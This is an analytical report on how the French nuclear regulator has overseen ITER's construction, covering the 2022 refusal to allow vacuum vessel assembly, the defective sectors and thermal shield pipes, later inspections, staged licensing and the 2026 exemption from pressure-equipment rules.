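The original text, *Décision n°2013-DC-0379 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013), did not mention the cryostat or define when assembly begins. ASN added both in later amendments. Assembly now begins when workers install the first piece of tokamak equipment. The listed equipment includes the vacuum vessel, the magnets, the cooling systems, the heating equipment and the fuel pipes. The operator must send its file at least a year before it plans to start.

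Much of the file covers things nobody can check once the vessel is closed. The operator must show that ultrasonic tests can find and measure flaws in the metal, justify the design margins of parts of the first barrier that inspectors cannot reach, and study a sudden rupture of the vessel. It must also address the risk of a hydrogen or dust explosion if air or water gets in, the dust that a disturbed plasma would produce, and how high groundwater could rise without endangering the installation. Another document sets out how the operator will test the detritiation system. The file must also include the list of vessel requirements that ASNR demanded in April 2026.

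It is unclear how this requirement fits the work already done on the site. Assembly of the vessel may begin only after ASNR authorises it, but according to ASNR, three of the nine vessel sectors were in the assembly pit by the end of 2025. Read literally, the definition of assembly covers those three sectors. ASNR may regard a sector held by temporary tools as positioned but not yet assembled, since a crane could lift it out again. But the ITER Organization reports that it has put the magnet coils of one sector in their final position and connected them to those of the neighbouring sector. In practice, the hold point seems to apply to joining the vessel sectors together, which is the hardest part to reverse.

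### What silence and refusal mean

Before its first plasma of ordinary hydrogen, the ITER Organization must send the regulator, ASNR, a description of the experiments, a risk analysis, a waste study and a list of the radioactive sources it will use. If ASNR makes no comments within a year, the operator may proceed as proposed without explicit approval. This early step carries little risk because ordinary hydrogen produces essentially no fusion neutrons in such a machine.

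The hold points contain no such clause. Under requirement 174-07, the operator must give a year's notice, but ASNR has no deadline for its answer. French administrative law often treats an authority's silence as acceptance, with exceptions. In its *Avis n° 2014-AV-0207 du 3 juillet 2014* (2014), ASN supported a list of nuclear decisions for which silence would count as refusal. Even if hold points are not on that list, an operator that took silence for "prior consent" would have a weak case. In 2022, ASN refused in writing a week before the earliest date on which assembly could have started.

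A refusal leaves the hold point in place. The operator pays no fine, may continue with other work, and can apply again with a better file. But on a project of this size, the delay can cost the operator far more than a fine.

### What inspectors check

ASNR relies on inspections between hold points. It carried out five in 2025, all on the site. In March the inspectors looked at what happens to parts and their paperwork when one contractor takes over from another. In May they examined a weld repair and preparations for testing the magnets. In August they reviewed ITER's new safety organisation and a problem with the positioning of a vessel sector, and in October the supervision of contractors. After the last inspection, on 3 December, ASNR published its findings in *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 3 décembre 2025* (2025), a letter to the Director-General dated 23 December.

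The inspectors sampled records of deviations and toured the assembly hall, the pit and the space beneath the reactor building. They spent much of their time on a suspected fraud that the ITER Organization had reported to ASNR on 24 November. A contractor making supports classed as important for safety had not met the requirement to coat them with paint that workers can clean of radioactive contamination. The contractor had worked on at least two packages. The ITER Organization had suspended the work concerned, and its first results seemed to confirm the fraud.

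ASNR asked for the deviation records, an analysis of the causes, and the results of checks on the contractor's other work. It also asked how ITER had supervised the manufacture of the supports and what the paint was for.

The inspectors also looked at the seismic bearings, the pads that support the reactor building and protect it in an earthquake. In 2018 the ITER Organization found that the slab above had separated from some of the outer bearings. It has measured the gaps every quarter since, except in summer 2025, and they are gradually closing as the building gets heavier. ASNR asked whether the missing measurement was itself a deviation, how ITER linked the measurements to the 2018 record, and how it tracks faults that take years to resolve.

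The last finding concerned a temporary central column in the pit. The column is anchored in the slab and helps hold the vessel sectors in position. When workers lowered the second sector in 2025, the column and the sectors moved unexpectedly. The ITER Organization added equipment to take up the load before lowering the third sector, and this kept the movement within acceptable limits. ASNR wanted to know how the earlier movement had affected the column's anchorage.

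ASNR made seven requests in all and marked none of them as a priority. The Director-General had two months to reply and had to give a date for every commitment he made. Some of the documents had no fixed deadline, however. ITER could send the fraud records once it had decided on corrective measures and finished its analysis.

The ITER Organization had detected the fraud and the movement of the column itself, and ASNR then tested how well it had responded. This is sensible, since five visits a year could never cover thousands of components, but it makes ASNR depend heavily on what the operator detects and records. Although the missing summer measurement was minor, without it nobody can show that the gaps kept closing during those months.

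### ITER's own inspectors and the public

An independent nuclear safety section carries out ITER's internal checks. It belongs to the safety and quality department, which reports directly to the Director-General. The section checks other teams' safety analyses, conducts inspections and handles relations with ASNR. The ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025* lists 14 internal inspections that year, nearly three times as many as ASNR made. During these inspections, the inspectors also examined manufacturers in Italy, India and the United States, and questioned the Russian domestic agency remotely.

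They found that designers and manufacturers were, on the whole, taking adequate account of safety rules, but wanted better plans for supervising contractors, more use of lessons from past problems, and better traceability. The section is independent of the teams that design and build the machine, but not of the Director-General. Its work usefully supplements ASNR's inspections but could not adequately replace them.

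A French law of 2006 on nuclear transparency requires operators to publish an information report every year, covering their safety measures, incidents, discharges and radioactive waste. ITER has done so since 2013. The operator writes the report and leaves out what the inspectors concluded. The table of ASNR's five inspections lists only their subjects, so readers have to look up ASNR's letters to find the criticisms.

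The local information commission gives residents another way to follow the project. The council of the Bouches-du-Rhône department set up the commission, which now covers both ITER and the neighbouring research centre of the CEA, France's atomic energy commission. In 2025 the ITER Organization asked the local commission for its opinion on the previous year's report. The local commission publishes its opinions in a quarterly magazine. It has no power over the licence, although ASN heard its representative before advising the government in 2012.

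### ASNR's criticisms of 2025

In its annual review, ASNR was not satisfied with how ITER managed safety in 2025. The ITER Organization had been reorganising its safety teams since October 2024 to give the units that design and build the machine more responsibility for safety. ASNR found that the reorganisation was still incomplete, both for safety and for the supervision of contractors. It wanted better traceability of safety-related work, and singled out how well deviations were handled and how much checking was done. It also found that ITER was not adequately accounting for the effects of its many technical changes.

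Traceability matters because the operator has to prove its case at a hold point, and for much of the vacuum vessel the proof will consist of records. Once the sectors are welded together and the machine has run, people will no longer be able to reach some of the welds and supports to re-examine them. Without a record of a repair, the operator may be unable to show that it is sound, even if it is. ITER's own inspectors, as well as the regulator, had raised concerns about traceability. The ITER Organization planned to apply again in 2026 for consent to assemble the vessel.

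## The January 2022 refusal to let vessel assembly begin

On 1 February 2021, the ITER Organization first asked for consent to assemble the vacuum vessel. Requirement 174-07 obliged it to give a year's notice, and the regulator, then called ASN, treated that year as its deadline for examining the file. ASN and IRSN's experts went through the file with ITER's engineers. On 25 January 2022, a week before the deadline, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, wrote to ITER's Director-General that assembly could not begin.

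The hold point stayed in place, although ASN had not concluded that the machine was dangerous. ASN explained in its annual report for 2022 that the file did not enable it to take a position on lifting the hold point.

ASN (2022) gave seven grounds for the refusal in a letter of under three pages. Most concerned the design and the calculations behind it, and one concerned two very large pieces of steel already on the site.

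### Neutrons and the people near them

Designers of a fusion machine need a figure for how many neutrons its structures will receive over its life. ASN's 2013 requirements put this at 0.3 megawatt-years of neutron energy per square metre, or roughly 4 × 10²⁴ neutrons through each square metre of wall. At 500 megawatts, ITER would reach that total in about half a year of continuous running, although its experiments will each last minutes and be spread over many years. ASN found that the organisation's planned "neutron budget" exceeded the design maximum, but did not state by how much.

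Most other safety figures depend on the estimated number of neutrons. Extra neutrons make steel, dust and cooling water more radioactive, so an engineer who underestimates that number will also underestimate the radiation dose in the corridor outside and the waste left at the end.

Radiation maps use the neutron figure to calculate the dose rate in each room, during a plasma and after it stops. Planners use them to decide who may go where and for how long. ASN found that ITER's maps did not show that exposure would be under control, which it called a major issue for a fusion installation. The maps did not correctly account for materials becoming more radioactive over the years. Someone repairing a pump late in the machine's life could receive a much higher dose than someone doing the same job near the start. ASN also wanted the organisation to calculate doses to people in rooms next to the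 nuclear buildings, using realistic but cautious assumptions for each operating mode.

The organisation had not finished designing the shielding meant to protect these people. It had also told ASN that it was very uncertain how much radioactive material an accident could release. Most of the radioactivity in a fusion machine is locked inside solid metal and would stay there if a cooling pipe burst. The danger comes from loose material, such as tritium and dust worn off the walls. (ASN's letter uses the term "fission products" here, which is odd for a fusion machine and presumably means activation products.) Engineers cannot size the ventilation and detritiation systems that capture the loose material without a reliable figure for how much there is. ASN warned that settling the figure might require redesigning systems attached to the vessel, which would change their weight.

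### The building under the reactor

The slab that carries the reactor is 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick, according to *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022). Gilles Perrier headed ITER's safety and quality department. To show that such a slab is strong enough, engineers build a computer model of the building, apply every load they expect and compare the resulting stresses with what the reinforced concrete can bear.

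ASN found that ITER's model no longer matched the building. The organisation had changed the design, in some cases only months earlier, without adding the new masses to the model, and fixing the radiation problems would shift the weight again. The organisation had also known since 2018 that there were gaps between the slab and some of its seismic bearings, but the model left them out. A bearing that does not touch the slab carries no load, so the bearings around it have to carry more.

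ITER's model also left out some extreme loads. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, France required nuclear sites to have a "hardened core" of equipment able to survive an earthquake more severe than the one in the ordinary design rules. The model did not include that earthquake or certain combinations of loads, such as heat stress together with the pressure from a complete release of helium. ITER's magnets need liquid helium to stay at minus 269 degrees Celsius. If the liquid escaped and warmed to room temperature, it would expand to about 700 times its volume and push on the walls around it.

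### How a radiation problem becomes a weight problem

Most of ASN's grounds for refusal are connected through the weight the slab must carry. Suppose the maps show that the dose rate in a room is ten times too high for the people who must work there. About 20 centimetres of concrete will absorb nine-tenths of the gamma rays that activated steel typically gives off. This concrete weighs about half a tonne per square metre, so a shield covering 200 square metres would weigh 100 tonnes. Steel or lead would make the shield thinner but not much lighter, because a shield's ability to stop gamma rays depends mainly on its mass per square metre.

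That extra weight rests on a slab that was poured years earlier and can no longer be made thicker. It also increases the force on the supports in an earthquake, since that force is the mass multiplied by the acceleration. If the model shows that the slab cannot bear the load, the engineers have to remove weight, and removing it from the shielding would raise the dose again.

The organisation could also send in robots instead of people, which would slow maintenance, or run fewer high-power experiments, which would produce fewer neutrons but also less science. ASN anticipated this problem. It wrote that if ITER could not reconcile low doses for workers with the strength of the building, it should explain how it would resolve the conflict and what this would mean for operating the machine.

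In 2014 ASN had let ITER pour the slab on condition that ITER check the weights against the final design before installing the equipment. In January 2022 there was still no final design. ASN therefore could not approve the slab and leave the shielding for later, because its decision on the slab depended on the shielding.

ASN asked for a stable design of the equipment associated with the vessel, not of everything on the site. That limit helps answer the objection that no first-of-a-kind research machine has a finished design when assembly starts, and that a regulator who insists on one may wait forever. Perrier made a mild version of this objection when he called technical discussions a normal part of the process for such a machine. ASN was also about to lose the chance to ask, since a reactor's weight is one of the few things its builders cannot easily change after assembly.

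### Two sectors that did not fit

The remaining ground concerned the vacuum vessel itself. Its nine sectors are wedges of double-walled steel, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes, according to *In pictures* (World Nuclear News, 2026), a report by the news service of the World Nuclear Association. Manufacturers make each sector by welding four segments together. Weld metal shrinks as it cools and pulls the steel out of shape, but the manufacturers had machined the segments' edges before this welding rather than after it. *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2025), a set of slides by ITER's Director-General, gives this sequence as the main reason for the problem.

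The distortions were small for objects of that size but larger than the specification allowed. They affected the bevels, the sloping edges that form a groove when two sectors stand side by side. Automated tools are supposed to travel along the groove and fill it with metal. If the groove is too narrow or crooked, the tools may not reach the bottom or may leave a flaw. ASN concluded that ITER could not guarantee that its planned methods for making and inspecting the welds would work.

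ASN urged the Director-General not to make any hard-to-reverse changes to the two sectors, so that he could still repair them. It said he should have the whole design reviewed in depth before applying again, preferably with help from outside the organisation, and then send a new, self-contained file.

### ITER's account of the refusal

A month later the ITER Organization published Perrier's article, which explained the hold point to its readers and described a noticeably smaller problem.

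| | ASN, January 2022 | Perrier, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What may not begin | Assembly of the tokamak inside the cryostat | Welding of the first two sectors to each other |
| Planned neutron exposure | Above the design maximum | Not mentioned |
| Radiation maps | Do not show that exposure is under control | Need "complementary explanation" |
| Shielding | Design unfinished | Maps must show that no extra shielding is needed |
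| Material an accident could release | Very uncertain | Not mentioned |
| Slab | Model omits new masses, bearing gaps and some extreme loads | Needs additional modelling |
| The two sectors | Welding and inspection methods may not work | "Limited" deviations, to be handled by adjusting the robotic welding |
| Next step | In-depth design review, then a new application | Key answers to ASN in the second quarter of 2022 |

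Perrier's wording on shielding shows that the organisation understood the difficulty. It wanted maps that would prove the existing shielding sufficient, so that the question of weight would not arise. But Perrier's article did not mention that the planned neutron exposure exceeded the design maximum or that ASN wanted a new application. He wrote that the refusal had "not impacted the ITER assembly schedule to date". Bernard Bigot, then Director-General, hoped ASN would lift the hold point in time to avoid a delay. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* quoted the organisation as aiming to send all its answers by the end of April.

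ASN's more cautious view of the sectors proved right. The organisation later repaired the edges of every sector that needed it, which took nearly three years. It is harder to judge whether ASN was right about the slab and the radiation maps, because it has not yet ruled on a second application.

### Where the hold point lies

The two sides also disagreed about what ITER was forbidden to do. ASN wrote that assembly of the tokamak could not begin. Perrier thought the forbidden step was welding two sectors in the pit, because the organisation considered that irreversible. In his view, crews could keep preparing sector modules, each made of a vessel sector, its thermal shield and two magnet coils, and lower them into the pit.

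ITER lowered the first sector into the pit in May 2022, less than four months after the letter. World Nuclear News' *Most complex lift to date completed at ITER* called the lift a major milestone. ASN mentioned in its annual report, without objecting, that the sector was in the pit.

The wording of requirement 174-07 supports ASN's broader version, since it counts the installation of the first piece of tokamak equipment as the start of assembly. But ASN's own conduct supports Perrier's. ASN advised against work on the sectors that would be difficult to reverse, which makes sense only if it expected other work on them to continue. In practice, it seems to have treated a module hanging in the pit as not yet assembled, because crews could still lift it out, as they soon had to.

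ASN enforced a narrower rule than the one it had written, which gave the ITER Organization a good deal of freedom and kept thousands of people at work while the engineers dealt with ASN's questions. But nobody outside the two organisations could tell from the published rule what was allowed. Enforcing a rule this way may be sensible, but it also makes it hard for the public to know when an operator has done something the regulator doesn't allow.

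### The cracked pipes

ASN's letter did not mention the defect that led to the module's removal. The thermal shield is a layer of steel panels, about 20 millimetres thick and originally coated with silver, between the vessel and the magnets. It keeps heat away from the magnets. About 23 kilometres of cooling pipe run across the panels of the vessel's shield. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* (2022) reports that helium tests in November 2021 found a leak in a shield component delivered the year before.

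The cause was stress corrosion cracking. Bending the pipes and welding them to the panels had left the metal under stress, and chlorine residues near some welds corroded it. Cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep had gone through the pipe wall. A leak in a finished machine would let helium into the vacuum that insulates the magnets, where crews could hardly reach it. This was mainly a threat to the machine's ability to work, because the shield is not a barrier against radioactive release.

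Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General after Bigot died in May 2022, decided that ITER had to assume all the shield panels might be affected. "The risk is too high," he said. The organisation announced both defects in November 2022, a year after the leak was found and six months after it lowered the module. It is unclear how much its engineers knew about the cause of the leak when they lowered the module.

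Until then, the organisation had considered repairing the edges of the vessel sector in the pit. But crews could not replace the pipes without taking the module apart, so they lifted it out in July 2023. ITER Organization's *Sector module insertion* gives the dates of both the first lift and the removal.

In its 2022 inspections, ASN found "a lack of safety culture" in ITER's treatment of some manufacturing deviations, such as the misshapen vessel sectors. It also stressed that the operator should provide information transparently, promptly and in full. ITER's council, which represents the members, reached a similar view in November 2022 and called for a proper quality culture across the whole project, including the domestic agencies that order the parts.

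### The repairs

To correct the sectors, workers built up the distorted edges with weld metal and checked the new metal with ultrasound and X-rays. They then bolted portable milling machines to the sectors and cut the edges to the right shape. For the thermal shield, contractors stripped off the old pipes, machined two millimetres from the panels to remove any hidden corrosion and fitted new pipes of a different stainless steel. They polished the surface instead of coating it with silver. The organisation had new shields made for two of the nine sectors as a precaution.

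On 10 April 2025, almost three years after the May 2022 lift, crews lowered the first repaired module, number 7, into the pit. Module 6, which crews had removed in 2023, went back into the pit in the summer of 2025. Repairs continued during these lifts, and the thermal shield programme finished only in July 2026, according to ITER Organization's *Tokamak assembly* (2026). The last repaired sector was ready on 2 September 2026.

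### How much of the delay the regulator caused

Under the 2016 schedule, ITER was to produce its first plasma at the end of 2025 and begin experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2035. The 2024 project plan delayed the deuterium-tritium experiments, which matter most, by about four years, to 2039. It also moved full magnetic energy from 2033 to 2036. Research is now due to start in 2034, but that date is not comparable with the 2025 first plasma, which was to be a brief, low-energy test before crews went back to installing components.

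In his slides, Barabaschi listed the causes as late deliveries, poor quality, issues with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. He did not say how much each contributed, but the order of events gives a rough idea.

Welding can't begin until two modules are in the pit. In February 2022 the ITER Organization had finished one, and Perrier expected the second to take several more months, plus time to install it and prepare for welding. ASN's refusal therefore caused little delay at first. By November the pipes had become the obstacle, and they would have stopped the work even if ASN had approved everything in January. Repairs then held up the project until April 2025. Since then the organisation has installed modules without asking for consent to weld them, and it now intends to join the sectors only when all nine are in place.

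So the hold point has probably not yet delayed the welding by itself. ASN's objections may still have slowed the project by requiring engineering work on shielding, masses and radiation maps, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of that delay. Barabaschi counted the "recovery of trust" with the regulator among the project's achievements of 2023 and 2024, which suggests that relations had themselves become a problem.

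The project was also late long before the January 2022 refusal. ITER's original date for first plasma was 2018, and the council moved it to 2025 before ASN had refused anything important. In July 2022, before it announced the defects, the organisation told World Nuclear News that it was already planning to revise the schedule, partly because of the pandemic. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022) also cites the uncertainty that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

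The cost of the repairs is harder to isolate. When it announced the defects, the organisation warned that the effect on cost and schedule would "not be insignificant". A recent estimate by the trade service NucNet puts the whole project at 22 billion euros but does not give a separate figure for the repairs.

ASN's refusal may have stopped the organisation from going ahead with its plan to adjust the welding robots to fit the misshapen grooves. In his slides, Barabaschi credits ASN with halting assembly over the sectors' edges, though he dates this to 2021, perhaps because ASN had raised the matter in discussions before it wrote the letter. But ASN deserves little credit for the discovery of the cracked pipes, which the organisation found through its own tests. ITER avoided welding the vessel together with defective pipes around it partly because the second module was so late that, even with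 ASN's permission, welding would probably not have begun before the extent of the cracking was known.

### The state of assembly in late 2026

Crews lowered the seventh module on 25 and 26 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives details from the ITER Organization's own article on the lift, *A tight squeeze*. This was the first module that had to fit between two already in place. The crew lowered it slightly further out than its final position, where the gap is wider, but the clearance at the sides still fell to 48 millimetres. The descent took four hours because the crew kept stopping to let the load settle.

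The work is about six months ahead of the 2024 plan. ITER's assembly manager expects the last two modules to be in place by early spring 2027, while NucNet reported that they would be in place in the second quarter. The last vessel sector reached the site on 2 October.

Welding comes next and is probably the hardest part of the assembly. The ITER Organization gave the job to the American nuclear company Westinghouse in June 2025, according to its article *Westinghouse wins major contract for vacuum vessel welding*. Nuclear News valued the contract at 180 million dollars. Hochwarth (2026) explained in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* that twelve robots have to join the nine sectors without pulling the ring out of shape. Weld shrinkage, which spoiled the sectors in the factory, could now distort a much larger object. In July 2026, teams were practising on a full-size mock-up with a machine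 that will travel around the inside of the vessel and X-ray the welds.

All this still requires ASNR's consent, which the ITER Organization planned to apply for in 2026. No new application or decision appears to have become public by early December 2026. The organisation also plans to update its preliminary safety report in 2027, so ASNR may have to judge the assembly application while the wider safety case is changing.

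Requirement 174-07 still calls for a year's notice, so an application filed at the end of 2026 would allow welding to start at the end of 2027 at the earliest, more than six months after the last module is due. Aligning the sectors and fitting instruments inside them will fill some of that time. If that work finishes before the year is up, the regulator's review will hold up welding for the first time.

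Meanwhile, engineers have been transferring the modules' weight from beams above the pit to the permanent supports underneath. They began in June 2026 and had removed four of the beams by 28 October, according to captions published by the ITER Organization. The seven modules now in the pit weigh about 1,100 tonnes each, or some 7,700 tonnes in total. ASNR has monitored the slab, and its inspection of March 2025, shortly before the first repaired module went in, covered how the slab behaves during assembly of the vessel. But the 2014 condition was meant to have the weights checked before the equipment was installed, and on the present schedule ASNR will rule on them when most or all of the modules are already in place. ASNR can still refuse, and the crews have shown that they can take a module out, though they would now have to draw it from between two others with less than five centimetres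 to spare on each side.

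## How the rules for ITER are being changed during construction

While ITER was being assembled, the ITER Organization asked the French regulator to change some of the rules the machine had to meet. In 2024 it proposed to prove ITER's safety one phase at a time instead of all at once. In March 2025 it asked to take the vacuum vessel out of the French rules on pressure equipment. The regulator, ASNR, has accepted the first proposal in principle but has not yet written it into ITER's requirements. It granted the second request in April 2026. Some of the rules were bound to fit ITER badly, because nobody has built a machine like it before. But a regulator that changes a rule because the operator finds it difficult may also be yielding to pressure from the operator.

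### The phases of the 2024 plan

ITER's council endorsed the overall approach of a new project plan in 2024. The plan divides the machine's working life into three phases, the first of which uses two kinds of plasma.

| Phase | Planned start | Plasma | Inner wall | Neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of research operations, first part | 2034 | Ordinary hydrogen | Temporary, without water cooling | Essentially none |
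| Start of research operations, second part | 2035 | Deuterium | Temporary, without water cooling | A small number |
| First deuterium-tritium phase (DT-1) | 2039 | Deuterium and tritium | Permanent, water-cooled | About 1/100 of the lifetime exposure |
| Second deuterium-tritium phase (DT-2) | After DT-1 | Deuterium and tritium | Permanent, water-cooled | The rest |

The limit of 1/100 comes from *The ITER project progress* (Becoulet, 2025), a set of slides by ITER's chief scientist. If the lifetime total is still the one in ASN's 2013 requirements, DT-1 would expose the structures to about as many neutrons as two days of continuous running at 500 megawatts, or about 400 pulses of 400 seconds each. That should be enough for ITER's main scientific goal, a plasma that gives off ten times the power used to heat it. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, October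 2025), a conference paper, gives 2044 as the target date.

Tritium will probably arrive some time after DT-1 begins. *Fusion research in a Deuterium-Tritium tokamak* (2025) projects that the operators will spend about two years repeating earlier tests with the new wall and the tritium plant, and that the first deuterium-tritium plasmas will come around 2042. The first deuterium plasma, planned for 2035, would come about two years before the creation decree's deadline.

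### Why ITER wants to prove safety in stages

A safety case for the whole life of the machine needs figures that nobody has measured. According to Barabaschi, the main uncertainties are how much dust the plasma will wear off the walls, how much radioactive corrosion the cooling water will carry, how much tritium will stay trapped in the machine, and how often equipment will fail. Engineers can estimate these from smaller machines and computer models. But if they choose cautious values, they need more shielding and larger clean-up systems, and the slab under ITER can carry only a limited weight.

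The ITER Organization therefore proposed to measure these things during operation. Hydrogen plasmas would show how hard a disturbed plasma pushes on the vessel and how reliably the control systems work. Deuterium plasmas would produce the first neutrons. Because deuterium behaves chemically almost exactly like tritium, they would also provide evidence of how much fuel the walls retain. In DT-1, staff could compare the radiation in each room with the maps that ASN criticised in 2022. The organization would base its safety case for DT-2 on those results.

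In its report on 2024, ASN wrote that this staged approach "seems appropriate for the exploratory nature of the ITER project" and noted that the creation decree provided for it. The decree requires separate consents for the first deuterium plasma and the first deuterium-tritium plasma. But the break between DT-1 and DT-2 is new, and neither the decree nor the 2013 resolution appears to require consent at that point. Barabaschi says the staged process would include defined hold points, each with an updated safety report. Unless ASNR makes the hold point before DT-2 a legal requirement, the most important stage of the staged safety case will have no legal force.

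### From beryllium to tungsten

The ITER Organization's new plan also changes the covering of the inner wall, which faces the plasma, from beryllium to tungsten. Beryllium is a very light metal that does little harm to a plasma when some of it wears off, but its dust can cause a serious lung disease. The plasma would also have eroded the beryllium quickly, and the eroded material traps tritium. Engineers had also learned that beryllium melted by a disturbed plasma could bridge the gaps between pieces of armour, letting electric currents through and producing large forces. Tungsten has a much higher melting point and is already standard in designs for fusion power stations.

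Replacing beryllium with tungsten mostly improves safety. According to the ITER Organization, it removes nearly all the risk from beryllium and makes the waste easier to manage. But a plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium, because tungsten atoms radiate its heat away. ITER therefore needs more heating equipment, and new buildings to hold it. Unlike beryllium, tungsten also does not capture stray oxygen, so the ITER Organization has added a system that coats the walls with boron using diborane, a toxic and flammable gas. The boron layers trap fuel, which operators must remove, and produce a new kind of waste. France's radioactive waste agency, Andra, has studied that waste and found no obstacle to accepting it.

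Tungsten is also about ten times as dense as beryllium, and weight was among ASN's reasons for refusing assembly in 2022.

ITER will first install a temporary wall with no water behind it, so a beam of runaway electrons (electrons that a collapsing plasma accelerates to nearly the speed of light) could damage it without causing a leak. *Thermal resilience of the ITER tungsten first wall to runaway electron impact* (2025) explains that operators can then run the machine up to its highest current before it becomes radioactive. By the time the permanent wall goes in, they expect to have made severe events so rare that its designers need to allow for only a few. The permanent wall's design therefore depends on the earlier phase going well.

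### What ASNR still wants

ASNR has not accepted the details of the changes. In its report on 2024, ASN complained that it could not yet form an overall view of the changes and their effects. Some of the changes altered the assumptions behind components it had already examined. ASN also wanted to know which technical files it would have to review at each stage.

A year later, ASNR still did not have the overall view. It expected the ITER Organization to provide it in 2026 with an application to amend the 2013 resolution. The organisation has to identify how each planned or current change affects nuclear safety, radiation protection and the environment. Barabaschi had already listed a request to update ITER's technical requirements among the documents sent to the regulator, but ASNR presumably regarded it as incomplete or preliminary. ASNR does not appear to have published an amended resolution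 by early December 2026.

The change to a tungsten wall shows why ASNR insists on reviewing all the changes together. Someone who reviewed only the tungsten would find a safer material. The extra heating, diborane and added weight that come with it would appear in other files, perhaps years later.

### Could ASNR still refuse a later phase?

The obvious objection to proving safety in stages is that each approval makes it harder to refuse the next. By the time ITER applies to start DT-2, its members will have spent decades and tens of billions of euros on it. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's share alone had risen to 25.8 billion euros. (This is more than NucNet's estimate for the whole project, so the two figures must count different things.) The host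 government also has a growing stake in ITER's success. *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the French research minister announced a ten-year national fusion strategy during a visit to Cadarache that included the ITER site.

A refusal to allow DT-2 would also come after DT-1 had made the reactor radioactive, so France would have to dismantle it in that state whether or not DT-2 went ahead.

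ASN recognised part of this problem and warned of a "potential industrial risk" if the organisation could not use what it had built and learned by one stage to show that the next was safe. ITER's members might then have paid for a machine they could not fully use, and they would bear the loss. The warning makes a later refusal easier to defend, because nobody could claim that ASN had promised approval, but it does not reduce the pressure ASNR's commissioners would face when they had to decide.

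Despite this objection, there are good reasons to license ITER in stages. The hydrogen phase carries almost no radiation hazard and the deuterium phase carries little, and measurements from them are better evidence than the assumptions a complete safety case would rely on today. If ASNR demanded proof for ITER's whole lifetime before the first plasma, it would probably get a longer document based on those same assumptions. Even after DT-1, a refusal to allow further operation would prevent about 99% of the planned neutron exposure and most of the long-lived radioactivity that comes with it.

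But the reply is weaker for DT-1 than for the phases before it. A limit on neutrons does not limit the tritium on the site, and a leak in DT-1 could be as serious as one in DT-2 if the stock were the same. ASNR could address this by setting a lower tritium limit for DT-1 than the decree's 4 kg. The data will also have gaps. The temporary wall is to have the same shape as the permanent one, but some of its panels may be coated steel or a tungsten alloy, which may not produce the same dust. A phase that delivers 1/100 of the lifetime neutron exposure can test the radiation maps well but provides little evidence of how steel and seals age under the full exposure.

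ITER's history offers some evidence on whether the regulator can withhold approval after members have spent a great deal of money. ASN did so in 2022, but ASNR still has not ruled on the weight of the seven modules now in the pit. The staged approach seems reasonable, provided that ASNR decides in advance what each phase must show. If it sets the standard only after seeing the results, the objection that past spending will influence its decisions will be much harder to answer.

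### The request to leave the pressure rules

French law has rules for equipment that holds fluids under pressure, such as boilers, tanks and pipes, because it can burst. The rules implement a European directive on ordinary industrial equipment, and France adds stricter ones for nuclear sites. ITER's vacuum vessel came under these rules because of its cooling water. The vessel has two steel walls, each 40 to 60 millimetres thick and about 400 millimetres apart, with water and steel shielding between them.

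The ITER Organization had itself proposed this classification in 2009. In *Exclusion de la Chambre à Vide d'ITER*, the document supporting the organisation's request, Martinez (2025) argues that the organisation should never have proposed it. The request relied on an exemption for casings and machinery, such as engines, turbines and pumps, in which pressure is not a significant factor in the design.

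The largest forces on ITER's vessel are electromagnetic. If the control system can no longer control the plasma's vertical position, the plasma drifts into the wall and drives electric currents through the steel, and the magnetic field pushes on those currents. To withstand this force, parts of the vessel need about 120 millimetres of steel, which the designers split between the two walls. Martinez argues that the walls would have to be just as thick without water between them.

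The water is at about 11 bar (11 times atmospheric pressure) when the machine is running. It reaches 18 bar at 180 degrees Celsius during baking, when operators heat the vessel to drive impurities out of the walls. The organisation had recently lowered the baking pressure to 18 bar, which also helped its case. It calculated that the worst plasma event would deform the vessel 4.43 times as much as the baking pressure and 14.86 times as much as the operating pressure.

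### What the experts found

The request went to the environment ministry in March 2025, and the ministry passed it to ASNR in June. ASNR's pressure equipment department then asked safety experts elsewhere in ASNR to check the calculations. Their reply, ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128* (2025), was noticeably less favourable to ITER.

The experts objected that the organisation had used a rare accident for the comparison, although its own guide called for normal operating conditions. When the organisation repeated the calculation with a milder and more frequent plasma event, the ratio fell to 2.7. Because the largest deformations occurred only in small areas, the experts also asked for the stresses across the whole vessel.

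| Comparison with the 18-bar baking pressure | Effect of electromagnetic forces relative to pressure |
|---|---|
| Deformation, rare event (ITER's first calculation) | 4.43 times |
| Deformation, more frequent event | 2.7 times |
| Stress in ordinary parts of the wall, more frequent event | At least 2.5 times |
| Stress around openings and other irregular places, more frequent event | At least 2 times |

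The experts also asked whether the nuclear pressure rules cover electromagnetic force, because the rules do not specify a kind of pressure. In the worst event, this force is equivalent to a pressure of about 13 bar, close to the water pressure. If the rules are meant to stop a vessel from bursting under any imposed force, they could apply to ITER's vessel after all. The experts did not recommend for or against the exemption.

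### The decision of April 2026

The ITER Organization had no comments on ASNR's draft decision, and the public could comment on it from 25 March to 8 April 2026. ASNR's commissioners signed the decision six days later. ASNR refers to the results of the consultation in the decision but does not describe them or say whether they changed anything.

ASNR accepted that electromagnetic forces determine the design and, citing the experts' opinion, described the forces from water pressure as small in comparison. This overstates the difference the experts found, since in some places the pressure causes half as much stress as the plasma event. ITER's argument about wall thickness is better and may well justify the exemption. But ASNR did not explain why it called such forces small, or answer the experts' point about bursting.

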